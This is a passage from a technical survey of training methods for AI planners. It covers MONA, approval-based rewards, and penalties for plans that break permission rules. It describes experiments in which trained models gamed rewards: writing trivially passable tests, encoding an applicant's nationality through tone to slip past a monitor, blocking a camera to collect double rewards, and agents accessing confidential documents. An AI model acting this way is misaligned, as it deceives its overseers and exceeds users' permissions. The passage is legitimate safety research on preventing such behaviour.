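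$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t).$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. An agent trained this way can still pursue long-term goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognize. It gains nothing by setting up a trick that would succeed later.

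In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code.

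In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The designers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

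The third used a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA.

MONA can reduce performance because an agent will not learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that baffled experts. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to the tests.

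The natural way to apply MONA to a planner is to treat the whole plan as one action. An overseer scores the plan before anyone carries it out, and the result of the run never reaches the planner. The overseer can then reject the step that opens the board minutes, even though that step would raise the reward.

Meta Plan Optimization, by contrast, scores plans by its frozen executor's results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar form of approval in the loan experiment. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hidden signals returned because the model learned to influence the frozen copy. Freezing the executor therefore does not stop a planner from learning plans that exploit the grader.

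### When the overseer misjudges the plan

One objection is that people and models judge plans poorly. Agent GPA's judge agreed only moderately with people about plan quality, and Planorama's users could barely tell which plan would help them. A planner trained on such judgments may learn to write plans that look good but work badly. MONA does not protect against this, because the plan counts as one step.

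*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows how much can depend on the overseer. In the original data for the grid world, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval led to none, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a classifier trained on sample runs. In the best test there was still no tampering, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided tampering only because it had learned so little.

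When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the grid world, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a setting where it performed well without tampering.

The objection is strongest when the overseer has to predict which plan will succeed. Recognising a forbidden step may be easier, since the overseer only has to compare the plan with a rule. The high share of confirmed violations in *Beyond Task Completion* gives this some support, but the judge there saw the whole run. A plan to "change the flight and refund the difference" doesn't show that the agent will switch the payment method without asking. Approval in advance can catch only the violations that appear in the plan, so someone still has to check the run.

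### Adding scores or ruling plans out

A reward can also combine outcomes and judgments. In PilotRL's second stage, Lu and colleagues add a score for the plan to the scores for format and final result. DeepSeek-V3 rates the plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, on how easily the agent can carry it out, and on format. It also scores the result, giving 2 points for an efficient success, 1 for a success with detours and 0 for a failure.

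None of these ratings measures whether the plan respects the user's permissions. The second rating also depends partly on what happened after the plan was written, because it covers whether the executor's actions matched the plan. Even if the ratings did cover permissions, adding them together would let a good result make up for a bad plan. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a plan with 0.9 for its result and 0.6 for its quality beats one with 0.5 and 0.9.

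Rewards that include a direct check of rule compliance have worked better. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports training with a weighted sum of rule compliance, correct answers and similarity to a model solution. Compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770 and correctness from 0.296 to 0.728. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents succeeded more often overall and more often without excess authority.

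Shen instead subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any run that broke a rule. If $V_s^*$ is the best reward available with a violation and $V_c^*$ the best without one, the best permitted run comes out ahead when

$$\lambda>V_s^*-V_c^* .$$

With $\lambda=1$, the trained agent completed 89.1% of 32 new tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% after training on the task reward alone. Both agents did all the required work.

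A stricter option is to rule out plans that lead to violations before ranking the rest. The difference matters most when violations are rare. Suppose a third plan for the financial summary, plan C, includes the instruction "check other relevant documents". It also earns 0.90 on average, but it leads the agent to the confidential minutes in only 5% of runs.

| Method | Plan A (no violations) | Plan B (always) | Plan C (5% of runs) |
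|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Outcome minus 1 for each run with a violation | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Runs with a violation count as 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Rule out plans with any violation | 0.80 | ruled out | ruled out if a violation is seen |

A penalty of 1 is enough to reject plan B, but plan C still beats plan A. Only the last method can reject plan C, and only after a run shows a violation. The chance that plan C shows no violation is 77% over five runs and 8% over 50. More runs help here because each one includes a check for the violation.

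A developer can still use plan B as the rejected plan in a pair with plan A. This teaches the planner to avoid the forbidden step, which discarding plan B would not do.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. A judge's false alarm can remove a good plan, and if every plan for a task leads to a violation, there is no chosen plan. Training also has to keep the outcome reward, since an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty alone, success fell to zero in every repetition. Compared with outcome training alone, training with both a penalty and an outcome reward reduced violations on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, with no clear change in the low success rate.

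A low violation rate can be misleading for the same reason. In the authorization study, splitting Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a planner and an executor lowered its violation rate from 61% to 8%. But the share of violation-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.
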